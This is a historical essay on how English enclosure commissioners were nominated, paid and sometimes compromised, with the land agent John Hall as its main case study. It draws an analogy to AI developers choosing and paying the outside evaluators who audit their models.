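# Enclosure commissioners chosen by landowners, and what they predict for auditors chosen by AI developers

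## Enclosure, the 1773 Act and what auditors do

Enclosure (spelled "inclosure" in statutes) replaced England's shared fields and commons with separately owned plots. Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, 3,828 of them from 1750 to 1819, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. The Acts covered about 6.8 million acres, which UK Parliament puts at just over a fifth of England. In the eighteenth century these were private Acts, each normally for one parish or township, and each named one or more commissioners to judge the villagers' claims and divide the land.

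The large landowners usually chose and paid those commissioners, just as companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now usually choose and pay the outside evaluators who assess their models. Enclosure offers a long record of what can happen when an interested party appoints the people who judge its case. Understanding that record requires some knowledge of how an English village farmed and of what Parliament did and did not enact in 1773.

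### Open fields and common rights

Under the open-field system, a village grew its crops in a few very large fields with no hedges between holdings. Slater, in *The English Peasantry and the Enclosure of Common Fields* (1907), reconstructed the arrangement at Henlow in Bedfordshire, where about 2,000 of the parish's 2,450 acres were still open in 1795. A farmer there with twenty acres would have worked about thirty strips, each of half an acre to an acre, scattered over three or four fields. Custom determined what he grew, and in any one year he would have had roughly five acres each of wheat, barley, and peas or beans, with another five lying fallow. The village's animals grazed the fallow field all year and moved on to the others once the farmers had brought in their crops.

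Beyond the ploughland lay common pasture and rougher ground known as waste. The lord of the manor generally owned the waste, but other people held common rights over it. A common right is a right to use somebody else's land, for example to graze a cow or cut fuel.

These rights had definite owners and a price. At Laxton in Nottinghamshire, where open fields survived into the twentieth century, Slater found that people held a right either by farming land in the open fields or by living in one of certain old cottages called tofts. Everyone in the village knew which cottages counted, and they let for about £2 a year more than others. Each right carried grazing for sheep, one vote at the villagers' meetings and one share, worth about fourteen shillings when Slater wrote, of the money from selling the hay on the unploughed edges of the fields. An elected "field jury" settled quarrels.

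Agricultural improvers thought the system wasteful, with some reason. In *English Farming Past and Present* (1917), Rowland Prothero, whom many historians cite as Lord Ernle, collected reports that surveyors wrote for the Board of Agriculture between 1793 and 1815. One surveyor in Gloucestershire knew of an acre that lay in eight pieces across a large field, so that its farmer had to walk two or three miles to see it all. Others described neighbours who let their drains block and flooded everyone else's strips. Prothero conceded that these surveyors were unlikely to be prejudiced in favour of open fields, and a few of them admitted that enclosure had brought no improvement in some places. He still judged that the balance of evidence overwhelmingly favoured separate occupation.

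Slater describes the complete enclosure of arable land as gathering each owner's scattered strips together, abolishing the common rights, and hedging the new plots. Hedging was expensive but simple. The other two steps required somebody to decide how much land in one block was worth the same as thirty strips of uneven quality, or the same as a right to graze sheep. Prothero quotes a Bedfordshire report of 1794 in which commissioners rated exhausted strips well below carefully farmed ones, so an owner whose tenant had farmed badly received less land. That may have been fair, but a commissioner who wanted to favour one owner could have done so through such valuations, and a small farmer would have struggled to prove it.

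### What the 1773 Act did

The *Inclosure Act 1773* has very little to do with this subject. Most of its text concerns ways to farm common fields, wastes and pastures better while they stayed common. Parliament called it an Act for the "better Cultivation, Improvement, and Regulation" of such land, and it got its short title from the Short Titles Act 1896.

Section 1 of the 1773 Act allowed three-fourths of the occupiers of a parish's open fields, counted by number and by value, to set farming rules that bound all of them. The landowners and the tithe owner (the clergyman, institution or layman entitled to a tenth of the produce) had to consent. One-third of the occupiers could call the meeting by fixing a notice to the church door at least twenty-one days before. Under section 2, the rules expired after six years or two rounds of the local crop rotation.

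The occupiers also elected one or more "field reeves" each May to see that people kept to the rules. The field reeve is the closest role in the Act to a commissioner, but the resemblance is weak, because he supervised ploughing and fencing for a year and could not award land.

The 1773 Act explicitly protected cottagers. Section 8 preserved in full the common rights of anyone who had such a right but no land in the open fields, unless that person agreed in writing to accept compensation or a limit. Any such agreement lapsed when the farming rules did. Under Section 9, occupiers who wanted to stop grazing their fields in common had to set aside an equivalent common for the cottagers, and a majority of the cottagers who had not already compromised their rights decided whether it was equivalent. Section 19 gave the same power to people who objected to new rules for shared pastures. Whether a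 piece of land made up for a lost right was the question most open to abuse, and Parliament left it to the people who stood to lose, while under the private Acts a commissioner decided it.

Some provisions did affect private interests in the land. Section 15 let the lord of the manor lease out up to a twelfth of the waste for up to four years if three-fourths of the commoners agreed, but the net rent had to be spent on improving the rest. Under section 23, a tithe owner who let his tithes during the six years could take only equal yearly or half-yearly payments, with no lump sum or gratuity. Section 27 left people free to enclose their own land where they already had full power to do so. None of the 28 sections mentions an enclosure commissioner, a petition for an enclosure bill or a permanent division of the land. No such section has been repealed either, since the repeals marked in the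 current text removed words from five sections but no entire section.

Hardly anyone used the Act. Prothero called it "almost a dead letter" and partly blamed the six-year limit. He found one certain case, at Hunmanby in the East Riding of Yorkshire. Slater relates that the farmer Isaac Leatham persuaded his neighbours there to replace their old three-year rotation with a six-year one that included turnips and sown grass, and to run their sheep as a single flock under two shepherds. Leatham wrote that the open field now served them as well as an enclosed one. Slater suspected that a few other villages, including Laxton, had also followed the Act, but admitted that he had no evidence. The Act could not be used to enclose a village, so enclosing Hunmanby in 1800 took a separate Act of Parliament.

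### How the Act came to be confused with the procedure

A widely read online encyclopedia gives a very different account. Its article on the Act says the 1773 law required a petition to Parliament from the landowner, the tithe holders and a majority of the people affected, after which a committee heard objections and commissioners visited the place and distributed the land. According to the article, landowners abused these powers by meeting privately and choosing their own solicitors, surveyors and commissioners, and in 1774 Parliament amended the Act to require a notice on the church door for three Sundays. The article cites chapter XI of Prothero's book for nearly all of this.

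The chapter does contain those details, but separately from the Act. Prothero opens with the 1773 Act and describes it correctly, including the field reeves and the six-year limit. Twenty-five pages later, after a long survey of English counties, he describes the "ordinary procedure" for enclosing land under parliamentary authority, including the petition, the committee, the commissioners, the secret meetings and the church-door notice. He never ties this procedure to the Act. His footnote for it cites Homer's *An essay on the nature and method of ascertaining the specifick shares*, which dates from 1766, seven years before the Act.

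The encyclopedia article seems to have combined the statute at the start of the chapter with the procedure at the end. The mistake is easy to make, given the 1773 Act's modern short title and its own requirement for a church-door notice, which was for the occupiers' farming meeting. The 1774 change was a standing order, one of the House of Commons' own rules for handling bills, and did not amend any Act. The same encyclopedia's broader articles on enclosure repeat the mistake, and one adds that the 1773 Act removed commoners' access to the land, which is nearly the opposite of what section 8 says.

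Commissioners were at work earlier. The pamphlet *An Enquiry into the Reasons for and against Inclosing the Open Fields* (1767) disputes the rise in land values that commissioners' valuations seemed to predict. Prothero dates public-notice clauses in enclosure bills from 1727, and according to UK Parliament's history, enclosure by Act became the norm from the 1750s.

In practice, the principal landowners made the main choices before Parliament saw anything. They agreed on terms and on whom to invite as commissioners and surveyors, according to the guide by the local history project Berkshire Enclosure. They then promoted a private bill that fixed the extent of the enclosure and appointed the commissioners, according to the North Yorkshire County Record Office. Once the bill became law, the commissioners heard claims, divided the land and issued an award. The National Archives' *How to look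 for... Enclosure Acts, awards and maps* explains that this legal document gave proof of ownership and boundaries. Below, "the 1773 procedure" means this private-Act practice as it stood in that period.

### Auditors and AI evaluators

An auditor is an outside party that checks an organisation's claims or conduct against a standard and reports the result. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. A pollution auditor measures a factory chimney's emissions and compares them with a legal limit. Shareholders, regulators and neighbours rely on these reports because they cannot easily check for themselves, so they may also struggle to tell a good report from a lenient one.

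An AI evaluator is an outside party that tests an AI model or reviews its developer's safety work. Evaluators commonly give the model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network, and count how many it completes. They may also try to get the model to ignore its safeguards. Some also read the developer's safety report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This review is clearly an audit, but a test score alone is not quite one, because someone must first decide what score would be too high for the model to pass.

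A commissioner had more power than either of them, because his award redistributed land, whereas an auditor's report leaves the decision to others. The comparison rests on a narrower similarity, which is that people who had no part in the appointment have to live with the judgment. A judge, inspector or auditor who comes to serve the party under examination is usually said to be captured. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision, since an auditor who knows where the next contract will come from may give the client the benefit of each doubt.

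### The powers inside an appointment

Appointing an auditor involves at least six powers: to select the auditor, to pay, to set the scope, to dismiss, to control publication and to hear appeals. Different people can hold these powers, but people tend to ask who "appoints" an auditor as if that were a single act.

A company can influence the results of its audits before they begin by choosing the auditors. If it knows which firms are strict, it can leave them off its list, and the reports taken together will then favor the company even if every auditor it hires is honest. Selection can also be shared, as when the lord of the manor, the tithe owner and the other proprietors each had a say in naming enclosure commissioners.

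Who pays an auditor and who chooses it are separate questions, although discussions of independence often treat them as one. A regulator can choose the auditor and bill the company. The company then has no way to reward a favorable verdict, provided it cannot also vary the fee.

Scope is the set of questions, systems and evidence that an audit covers. An evaluator who is allowed to test only an early version of a model, or who sees a summary of the developer's experiments instead of the raw results, can write a report that misses the problem even though every sentence in it is true. Control over scope is therefore probably the easiest of the six powers to use without anyone noticing.

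Once the work is under way, it matters who can dismiss the person doing it and who can name a replacement. Under a local enclosure Act reproduced by the Badsey Society, if a commissioner died, refused to act or became incapable of acting, a majority "in value" of the proprietors chose the successor. Value was measured by land-tax assessments, so a few large owners could outvote everyone else in the village. A field reeve under the 1773 Act needed a majority by number as well as by value.

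If a company can hold back a bad report or release only the flattering pages, a strict auditor can be nearly as useful to it as a soft one. Appeals can also favour the company if only it can challenge a verdict, because it will contest the errors that hurt it and keep quiet about those that help it. The remaining errors will mostly be in its favour, even if the auditor made them evenly in both directions.

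A reform that transfers only one of these powers may achieve little. If a regulator selects the evaluator but the developer still decides which model and records the evaluator may see, the developer keeps much of its influence over the result.

### When softening a report pays

The pull on an auditor who hopes for more work can be written as an inequality. On money alone, the auditor gains by softening a report when

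(r_soft − r_strict) × V > p × L

Here r_soft is the chance that the client rehires the auditor after a soft report, r_strict is the chance after a strict one, and V is the value of the future work. The chance that somebody exposes the soft report is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits, licences and other clients. The left side is the expected gain from pleasing the client, and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught.

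These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. An auditor has a 0.9 chance of being rehired after a soft report and a 0.6 chance after a strict one, with £1,000,000 of future work at stake. The expected gain from softening the report is therefore £300,000 (0.3 × £1,000,000). If the chance of exposure is 0.05 and the resulting loss is £2,000,000, the expected cost is £100,000, so the auditor's expected net gain from softening is £200,000.

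If the chance of exposure rises to 0.2, perhaps because a second inspector repeats some of the audits, the expected cost becomes £400,000 and softening no longer pays. The break-even point is p = 0.15. Heavier penalties could also deter softening with p left at 0.05, but the loss would have to exceed £6,000,000, three times the original figure, and a small firm might not have that much to lose.

If a third party assigns auditors without regard to their verdicts, the chance of future work is the same after a soft report as after a strict one. Then r_soft − r_strict is zero, and so is the whole left side of the inequality. With any real risk of exposure, an auditor can expect to lose by softening a report.

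The terms are harder to estimate for an enclosure commissioner, though the record contains some hints. The 3,828 Acts of 1750–1819 average about fifty-five a year, so there was a steady supply of further appointments for a man whom landowners trusted, and V need not have been small. The chance of exposure was probably low in disputes over the value of a strip or a grazing right, because there was no agreed correct figure to check the award against. Some AI evaluations are hard to check for the same reason. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model completes a task, but it is much harder to show that a judgment such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" was too generous.

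The inequality leaves out three factors. Many auditors care about getting the answer right, which pushes them towards strictness whichever side is larger. A client who hires only naturally lenient auditors doesn't need to tempt them. Thorough work also takes time, so an auditor with no reason to flatter the client may still do a careless job. Even when a third party assigns the auditor, the audited company may remain free to buy other services from it, such as tax advice. The company can then give that work to auditors who were lenient, which raises the left side of the inequality above zero again.

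## How the commissioners for a parish were chosen and paid

The first public meeting about enclosing North Dalton, in the East Riding of Yorkshire, was held in May 1777 in Market Weighton, about five miles away. James Collins, the solicitor, had written to the principal owners and advertised in two York newspapers to reach everyone else. Seven of a possible twenty-eight people came. Collins had been working on the scheme since the previous year. He was also the agent of the Duke of Devonshire, who owned much of the township.

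Crowther (1983), in *Parliamentary enclosure in eastern Yorkshire, 1725-1860*, traced North Dalton and about 150 other enclosures through solicitors' papers, newspapers and the journals of the House of Commons. The larger owners generally discussed an enclosure in private first. They met often at race meetings and assembly rooms, and their discussions left few written records. Some of the public meetings that followed drew more people than North Dalton's. Twenty-eight people attended the February 1800 meeting on enclosing North Frodingham, roughly half of those who eventually received land in the township. Together they owned 82 of the 94 oxgangs in the open fields (an oxgang was a local measure of ten to over twenty acres).

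The owners formally chose the solicitor at the first meeting, though Crowther thinks the promoters had probably settled on him already. He tracked down absent owners, drafted the petition and the bill, and took the bill through Parliament. Once it passed, he became clerk to the commissioners, kept their minutes and drew up the award. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1844 that the commissioner was "in most cases, the nominee of the Solicitor". By then a single commissioner often did the whole job, so the remark may fit the panels of the 1770s less well.

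Owners often picked the surveyor at these early meetings too, although a few Acts left that choice to the commissioners. George Maxwell, who had sat on more than a hundred commissions, told a parliamentary committee in 1800 that he disliked owners picking the surveyor. He said that a surveyor they had picked thought of himself as their servant and often told some of them things they ought not to know.

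### Three nominations

In eastern Yorkshire the lord of the manor usually chose one commissioner, the tithe owner another, and the remaining proprietors a third. Firm evidence of who nominated whom begins only in about 1790, when Acts began to specify who could replace a commissioner who died. Turner (1973), in *Some Social and Economic Considerations of Parliamentary Enclosure in Buckinghamshire. 1738-1865*, found that much the same arrangement became usual in Buckinghamshire in the last third of the eighteenth century.

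The remaining proprietors chose their commissioner by a vote weighted by the value of their land, and Turner notes that one owner with 51 per cent of a parish automatically counted as "the majority". The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who visited the East Riding in the late 1760s, objected to this. He wrote in 1770 that a small owner might have everything he possessed at stake, yet had almost no influence over the wording of the Act or the choice of commissioner. The commissioners therefore had little reason to attend to his interests.

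The tithe owner chose a third of the panel because an enclosure that replaced his tithes could not go ahead without him. At South Cave, a dispute over how much land he should receive delayed the enclosure for twenty years, until the owners gave up and enclosed without replacing the tithes. Tithe owners were exempt from the costs of enclosure, including the cost of the panel, and the other proprietors also paid for the fence around the tithe owner's new land.

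Even large landowners did not always have a say in the choice of commissioners. At Newport Pagnell in 1794, the lord of the manor and the leading landowner petitioned for an enclosure and nominated the commissioners between them. According to Turner, every other notable landowner in the parish signed a counter-petition. They complained that nobody had consulted them, that they had never heard of the proposed commissioners, and that two guineas (£2 2s.) a day was too much to pay them. That was the normal rate in Buckinghamshire by then. Parliament passed the bill with amendments, which the records do not show, and the commissioners received two guineas a day.

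Panels of three were common, but far from universal. Crowther set her own count beside one that the historian W. E. Tate had made for Oxfordshire:

| Commissioners on the panel | Eastern Yorkshire (152 enclosures) | Oxfordshire (149 enclosures) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 33 (21.7%) | 69 (46.3%) |
| Three | 107 (70.4%) | 56 (37.6%) |
| More than three | 12 (7.9%) | 24 (16.1%) |

The three-interest formula, in which the lord, the tithe owner and the other proprietors each had their own commissioner, describes eastern Yorkshire well but Oxfordshire only roughly, since eleven enclosures there had no commissioner at all. Early panels could be large. Ashendon in Buckinghamshire had seven commissioners in 1738, and one enclosure in Lincolnshire had twenty-three. As complaints about expense grew, owners cut the numbers, and the last twenty Oxfordshire enclosures averaged 1.2 commissioners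 each. A single commissioner cost less, but the three interests could no longer each have their own.

A memorandum from the 1760s about Walkington, near Beverley, shows how carefully people counted these seats. The Bishop of Durham and a layman, Henry Liddell, owned woods there in which the villagers had grazing rights. At a public meeting in December 1763, the proprietors had unanimously rejected the Bishop's terms and laughed at them. According to the memorandum, if the Bishop named one commissioner and the rector another, those two would be a majority on a panel of three and could "carry anything against the Proprietors". Liddell, as lord of the manor and owner of tithes, would also want a nominee, so there would have to be at least four commissioners.

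A panel of four would have weakened the Bishop and the rector, because their two commissioners would have needed a third vote, and the panel would have split evenly if Liddell's commissioner sided with the proprietors'. When Walkington finally got its Act in 1794, the panel had five members. The Bishop, the rector and the lord of the manor each chose one, and the majority of the proprietors chose two. Neither the two church nominees nor the two proprietors' nominees had a majority, so the lord's nominee decided whenever the two pairs disagreed. After the award, one owner complained that, from what he had heard, only a majority of the five had agreed to the compensation.

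### Consent counted by value

Before Parliament would pass a bill, the promoters had to show how much of the parish's property belonged to owners who supported it. In an invented parish of 2,000 equally valuable acres, the lord of the manor owns 900, two gentlemen own 400 and 300, and forty smallholders own ten each. If the lord and both gentlemen sign and all the smallholders refuse, the bill has the consent of only 7 per cent of the owners, but they hold 1,600 acres, or 80 per cent of the property.

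The smallholders have no more power over the choice of commissioners. The proprietors other than the lord, who has his own nominee, hold 1,100 acres. The two gentlemen own 700 of these, so they can pick the third commissioner by themselves. The smallholders can win that vote only if one of the gentlemen joins them.

Accounts differ on how large a share Parliament wanted. Homer, the clergyman and commissioner whose essay Prothero used, gave three-quarters in 1766. Witnesses before the parliamentary committee of 1800 mostly said four-fifths, and Crowther found that promoters in eastern Yorkshire generally worked to that figure. Under the South Cave minutes of 1778, no one could draw up a petition until the owners of four-fifths had signed. According to the Berkshire guide *The processes of parliamentary enclosure*, a simple majority by value was legally enough. Tate found no minimum in any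 statute or standing order. The historian Sheila Lambert traced the three-quarters figure to the voting rule in the 1773 Act, but Homer had published it seven years earlier.

Parliament did not apply any of these figures consistently. In 1810 it passed a bill for Gowthorpe although the owners of 29 per cent of the property, measured by land tax, had not consented. This caused little injustice, since only three owners received land. Parliament also passed a bill for Princes Risborough in Buckinghamshire, which was much harder to justify. On the figures given to the Commons in 1820, the owners of 2,090 of the 3,878 acres (54 per cent) consented, the owners of 1,087 acres objected, and the rest were neutral. Excluding the neutral acres raises the share in favour to only 66 per cent. By the opponents' count, only 31 of the 172 proprietors supported the bill, and they held slightly less property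 than those against it.

A bill for Quainton, also in Buckinghamshire, failed in 1801 with similar support. Eight owners consented, twenty-two refused and four were neutral. The eight held only about 23 of some 44 yardlands, another local measure, in the open fields that the bill would divide. They paid about 82 per cent of the land tax, but that figure included land enclosed long before. The opponents pointed out that property was almost evenly split and that owners were three to one against, and the bill went no further. Quainton stayed open until an Act of 1840. Four-fifths support therefore made a bill fairly safe, while with much less the outcome depended on how Parliament viewed the particular case. From 1836 a general Act let owners enclose with the consent of two-thirds by value.

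The choice of what to count could move a parish across these lines. Promoters might measure consent in acres, oxgangs, common rights, rent or land tax, and Crowther suspects that they picked whichever looked best. At Hollym and Withernsea in 1793, the Commons was told of 3,207 acres, but the commissioners later divided only 1,899. The owners who objected or stayed neutral held about 12 per cent of the larger total and 20 per cent of the smaller one. Nobody recorded what the cottagers with common rights thought, since the count was of land. In the invented parish, consent falls to 65 per cent if the gentleman with 300 acres also refuses to sign. If the lord has another 500 acres of old enclosures and the promoters include them, it rises to 72 per cent.

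The House sent each bill to a committee on which local members were prominent. Opponents could submit a counter-petition, but they normally had to pay for it. The eight owners who fought the Burton Pidsea bill in 1760 ran up nearly £255 in costs, and made the other owners add this to the general costs as a condition of letting the enclosure through. Counter-petitioners in eastern Yorkshire opposed nineteen bills, of which sixteen passed, sometimes with changes that satisfied the opponents.

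Most enclosures there met much less resistance. The committee reported no dissent for 73 of the 139 Acts. Some of that silence must have been real agreement, because enclosure could raise the value of small holdings as well as large ones. Opposition at Wallingfen, a huge common, is harder to judge. The owners of 93 of its 858 rights refused, about 11 per cent. But 106 of the 280 individuals who received land got less than five acres, roughly what a single right was worth, and Crowther calculates that almost nine in ten of these small owners could have been against it.

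### From the Act to the award

The commissioners usually held their first meeting a month or two after the Act passed, took an oath of impartiality and called for claims. Each owner had to set out in writing what land and rights he had. The clerk then made the list available, often at an inn, so that neighbours could object. People who could not write needed someone else to write their claims, and an official witness in 1844 knew of small owners who had lost their entitlement because they never put in a claim. Owners who did claim often got what they asked for. John Hodgson of South Cave wrote to the commissioners asking them to put the land for his common right next to his croft, and they agreed. The request was easy to grant because the plot was only about an acre and small plots near the village suited everyone.

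The surveyor measured the fields, but valuing them was a separate job. In eastern Yorkshire the commissioners did it themselves, while those in Buckinghamshire relied on "quality men", often local farmers, until the early 1790s.

Turner found a quarrel about this in the 1776 minutes for Hartwell and Stone. One of the commissioners, Francis Burton, objected to the way his colleagues were adjusting the valuation, and the panel sought a legal opinion on whether it could overrule the quality men. In September Burton and one other commissioner approved the valuation book, and two others rejected it. Neither Burton nor his ally came to another meeting, and the other three of the five commissioners finished the enclosure.

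Once the claims and the valuation were settled, the commissioners decided who would get which plot, and the surveyor staked the plots out. The owners took over their plots, usually within a year or two of the Act, and had a few months to fence them at their own expense. The award came last and could take years longer because of paperwork. Once the commissioners had signed it, an owner who felt cheated had little practical chance of changing it.

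### Fees and expenses

Proprietors agreed at the start how they would share the cost, according to North Yorkshire Archives. Normally each of them, apart from the tithe owner, paid in proportion to the value of the land he received. The owners who had no real say over the commissioners therefore helped to pay them. Small owners could pay more per acre. At Preston in Holderness, people with tiny plots paid 38 to 42 shillings an acre, while those with more than twenty-five acres paid 26 to 28 (there were twenty shillings in a pound). Crowther thinks the likely reason is that small plots lay close to the village, where land was worth more. Fencing was extra and often cost at least as much again.

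Commissioners charged by the day. In eastern Yorkshire the rate rose from a guinea plus expenses in the early 1760s to a guinea and a half, and then to between two and three guineas after 1805. The three commissioners at North Dalton worked 38, 62 and 63 days and received £59 17s., £97 13s. and £99 4s. 6d. A labourer then earned somewhat more than £15 a year, so the two busier commissioners each made about six years of a labourer's wages for roughly two months' work. Payments to the three commissioners made up 20 per cent of the total cost of the enclosure. The surveyor's pay accounted for 12 per cent, the solicitor's bill and the expense of the Act for 32 per cent, and fencing the tithe owner's land for another 20 per cent.

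Nobody outside the panel had much control over these bills. The commissioners set the rate that each owner had to pay and could seize the goods of anyone who did not pay it, as those at Stoke Mandeville in Buckinghamshire threatened to do. Young called them "party, judge and jury in the whole affair of paying themselves". The evidence supports him on this point, since commissioners did not have to produce detailed accounts until the Commons changed its rules in 1774. Even afterwards access could be limited, as at Hollym and Withernsea, where the Act of 1793 allowed only owners of more than fifty acres to see the account book, for a fee of sixpence. Young also accused commissioners of dragging out their work, but this was less fair to those he had observed, who in the 1760s completed more than four-fifths of eastern Yorkshire enclosures within three years of the Act.

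Daily pay rewarded slow work and generous claims for travel. In one Warwickshire enclosure the work took 68 days, but a commissioner charged three guineas a day for 183 days because he counted his journeys. At Hanslope in Buckinghamshire, between 1778 and 1780, James King attended on 59 days and received about £101, while John Mitchell attended on 40 and received almost £176. Turner could explain Mitchell's pay only by excessive expenses. Some owners tried other terms. At Whaddon in 1830 the rate was four guineas a day for the first three years and two guineas after that. Four Buckinghamshire enclosures paid a fixed sum, and Turner found that their commissioners finished remarkably quickly. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect when extra days earn no extra money.

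### Men who served again and again

A small group of commissioners did much of the work. Turner counted 143 commissioners in Buckinghamshire, of whom 83 served there only once, while John Fellows served 29 times. Francis Burton, the man who walked out at Hartwell, had worked on at least 64 enclosures in several counties when he died in 1777. John Outram handled 24 enclosures at once in eastern Yorkshire, though he still died owing £11,400. But each new appointment could be worth several times a labourer's yearly wage, and a commissioner whom the owners trusted could hope for dozens.

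An experienced commissioner could also help create his own work. In 1795 the promoters at Quainton hired Fellows and another well-known commissioner to report on whether enclosure would pay. Fellows then supplied the arguments for the bill of 1801. Two years after taking on Quainton, he had secured a seat on the panel at Stoke Mandeville and suggested a colleague for the third place. Christ's Hospital, the charitable foundation, wanted someone else, but Fellows's candidate got the place.

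Few commissioners worked for only one kind of client. In the cases where Crowther could tell who had nominated John Hall, the lord of the manor did so eight times, the tithe owner eight times and the general body of proprietors seven times. This record is equally consistent with Hall being a neutral expert whom all sides respected and with his knowing how to please large owners, who usually controlled the proprietors' choice too. Hall was also Lord Hotham's land agent, and bought land for him in places that Hall was dividing as a commissioner.

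The Board of Agriculture's *General Report on Enclosures* (1808) argued that reputation kept commissioners honest: "if they award unjustly they will not be employed". Crowther answers that their next job depended on satisfying the larger proprietors, who chose them. A commissioner might earn respect for treating cottagers fairly, but cottagers did not appoint commissioners.

Some nominees were more openly tied to one patron. William Whitelock served on seven enclosures in eastern Yorkshire, six times as the Church's nominee and once as the only commissioner. The Duke of Devonshire brought in Samuel Brailsford from Derbyshire, where the Duke had his family seat, for Market Weighton in 1773 and Goodmanham in 1775. When the Duke's side nominated him again for North Dalton, Brailsford wrote to the Duke's agent, Collins, "I will be glad to do all in my power to serve the Duke." Collins was also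 the solicitor and clerk for the whole enclosure. Brailsford did not serve there in the end, and Miles Dawson, a Yorkshire surveyor, took his place. Between 1794 and 1803 the Duke chose a member of the Dawson family every time he named a commissioner in the region.

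## The landowner's agent who served as commissioner at Etton and South Dalton

John Hall, whom lords, tithe owners and other proprietors had all nominated as commissioner, managed the Hotham family's estates from 1794 until 1831. His father held the job before him and his son after him. The Halls were also the Hothams' tenants, and farmed more than three-quarters of the land in Scorborough township. Hall's letters to his employer, Beaumont, Lord Hotham, are among the family's papers in Hull. Crowther used them to trace Hall's work on three enclosures, in each of which he divided a parish while buying land there for Hotham.

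Hotham explained his aims in a memorandum he wrote for his heir in 1855. He had inherited scattered properties, with the least land in South Dalton, where the family's house stood, and "little or nothing" in neighbouring Etton. He wanted to build a compact estate around the house, so he "encouraged the Enclosure of Etton and Dalton", which let him make numerous purchases in both. By 1855 he had bought about 83 properties there and in nearby parishes for more than £187,700.

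### Nominated by the Rector

Etton's Act passed in 1818 and its award followed in 1820. Hotham then owned too little land there to have the right to choose a commissioner when the Act passed, and the Rector nominated Hall. Another of the three commissioners, William Ware, was the agent of one of the largest proprietors. The House of Commons had barred such agents from serving since 1801, but the other owners dropped their objection to Ware so that the enclosure could go ahead.

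Hotham received 916 acres in the award, 632 of which he had bought since the Act from large and small owners. Hall was buying land for him while also valuing and allotting the parish as a commissioner. That work told Hall what each holding was worth, what the enclosure would probably cost and which owners were worried about paying for it. He could approach those owners with an offer before anyone else knew they might sell.

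The Rector's nomination did not make Hall independent of Hotham, since Hall still worked for him and rented his land. Hotham therefore had no need to influence Hall with the hope of another appointment. The Rector presumably wanted somebody competent to look after the church's interests, and Hall could do that well while buying other people's land for Hotham. A check on the day of the appointment would also have missed most of the problem, because Hotham's stake in Etton was small before Hall's later purchases.

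How Hall treated the sellers at Etton is less clear, because the surviving letters begin in January 1820, after Hotham had made most of his purchases. The prices varied a good deal. Hotham paid about £44 an acre for John Gilbey's land and about £25 an acre for Thomas Clarke's. Differences in soil or buildings could explain that, so the prices alone are not proof that Hall cheated anyone.

Some owners needed money. In October 1819 Elizabeth Watson, a Beverley widow, and the three commissioners conveyed an allotment of about 39 acres to a buyer from a nearby village to pay for enclosure, according to a deed in the catalogue of the Hull History Centre. The commissioners who set the owners' bills also took part in a sale to pay one of those bills. Hotham, the most active buyer in the parish, did not buy this allotment, but one of the three commissioners was working for him.

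### A colleague with no experience

The letters contain far more about South Dalton, where Hotham was lord of the manor. At the first meeting about enclosing it, Hall spoke for Hotham and told the other owners that Hotham would require an eighteenth of the common and the right to name a commissioner. Hotham named Hall, who then judged every owner's claim, including Hotham's.

The Rector, Francis Best, suggested two commissioners instead of three, to save money, and offered to choose the second jointly with the remaining owners. Only two of the owners present, John Hart and Francis Leake, opposed the enclosure. They objected to paying the Rector for his tithes in cash and wanted to give him land instead. They wanted Thomas Musgrave, a farmer from near Howden, as the second commissioner.

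Hall was happy to accept Musgrave. He told Hotham that Musgrave was very intelligent but had never done such work, and would therefore be "much like a child in arms". Hall served on 34 enclosures in the East Riding, whereas South Dalton was Musgrave's only one. The proprietors also agreed to an umpire, but he had to be one of three men Hall named. They chose John Lee, whom Hall knew well.

The arrangement was balanced on paper, since the lord had one commissioner, the two men most likely to quarrel with him had the other, and an umpire could settle disagreements between the commissioners. But Musgrave could only take a dispute to the umpire if he noticed that there was something to dispute. In December 1822 Hall wrote that he had kept Musgrave "entirely in the background" and that Musgrave did not know about his calculations. Hall added that he had explained them so fully to Hotham that Hotham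 would "be qualified for a Commissioner" himself.

Some of the small owners had trusted Hall. He reported that people had at first hinted that he ought not to be a commissioner, but now all said he should be the only one. Hall had good reason to please his employer, but his account is still plausible because he was experienced and local, and a single commissioner would have cost the owners less.

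### What the sellers did not know

Parliament passed the South Dalton Act in 1822 without opposition, and the commissioners first met on 27 June. The surveyors began work in August, and the valuation was to follow the harvest. Before the commissioners had valued anything, Hall asked Hotham to decide "where you think Hart would least annoy us", and said he would try to put Hart there. Hart's new land was supposed to match his old holding in value. Hall could have met that requirement exactly and still put Hart wherever suited Hotham, and a check of the valuation would not have revealed it.

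Hall's knowledge of the valuation mattered more to the people who were selling. Anyone who sold a common right during an enclosure was selling a claim to a plot of land whose size the commissioners had not yet announced. A buyer who gave £160 for a right paid about £27 an acre if it brought six acres, but about £19 if it brought eight and a quarter. The seller had to guess the acreage, which Hall was calculating. On 22 December 1822, when he had dozens of purchases in progress, Hall told Hotham, "No person yet knows the quantities but myself". He also wrote that the common rights were worth more than their owners expected.

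John Sherwood, a yeoman farmer, was one of those owners. In November he asked £630 for his house and common right, and Hall offered £500. In December Sherwood accepted £550 for the house, the small yard beside it and the common right. Hall then told Hotham that the property would be worth more than he had expected once the land was allotted, and that Sherwood would have asked for more if he had known. Sherwood had named his price without knowing how much land the right would bring, so the £80 he gave up in bargaining does not measure his loss.

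Crowther points out that a commissioner in Hall's position could also have used false figures to frighten owners into selling. In her examples, Hall kept quiet rather than lying. The sellers would have found his silence hard to detect, since he had told them nothing that would later turn out to be untrue.

Hall made similar purchases at Cherry Burton, the next parish to be enclosed, where he was again a commissioner. In January 1823 he bought two common rights there for Hotham at £160 each. He hoped that together they would come to more than sixteen acres, though he could not say exactly how many. The award of 1829 gave just over sixteen and a half. The Act dates from 1823 and had probably not yet passed when Hall made this estimate, so he may have relied more on long experience than on his office. An outside expert could perhaps have guessed as well, but Hall went on to help decide how many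 acres each right received.

### Sellers who wanted a farm

Sherwood had another reason not to bargain hard. In 1809 he mortgaged nine oxgangs of land to Samuel Hall, John Hall's brother, and in 1816 he sold them to Hotham. He had farmed them as Hotham's tenant since then, and he hoped for a good farm after the enclosure. In Crowther's view, he did not dare offend either Hotham or Hall.

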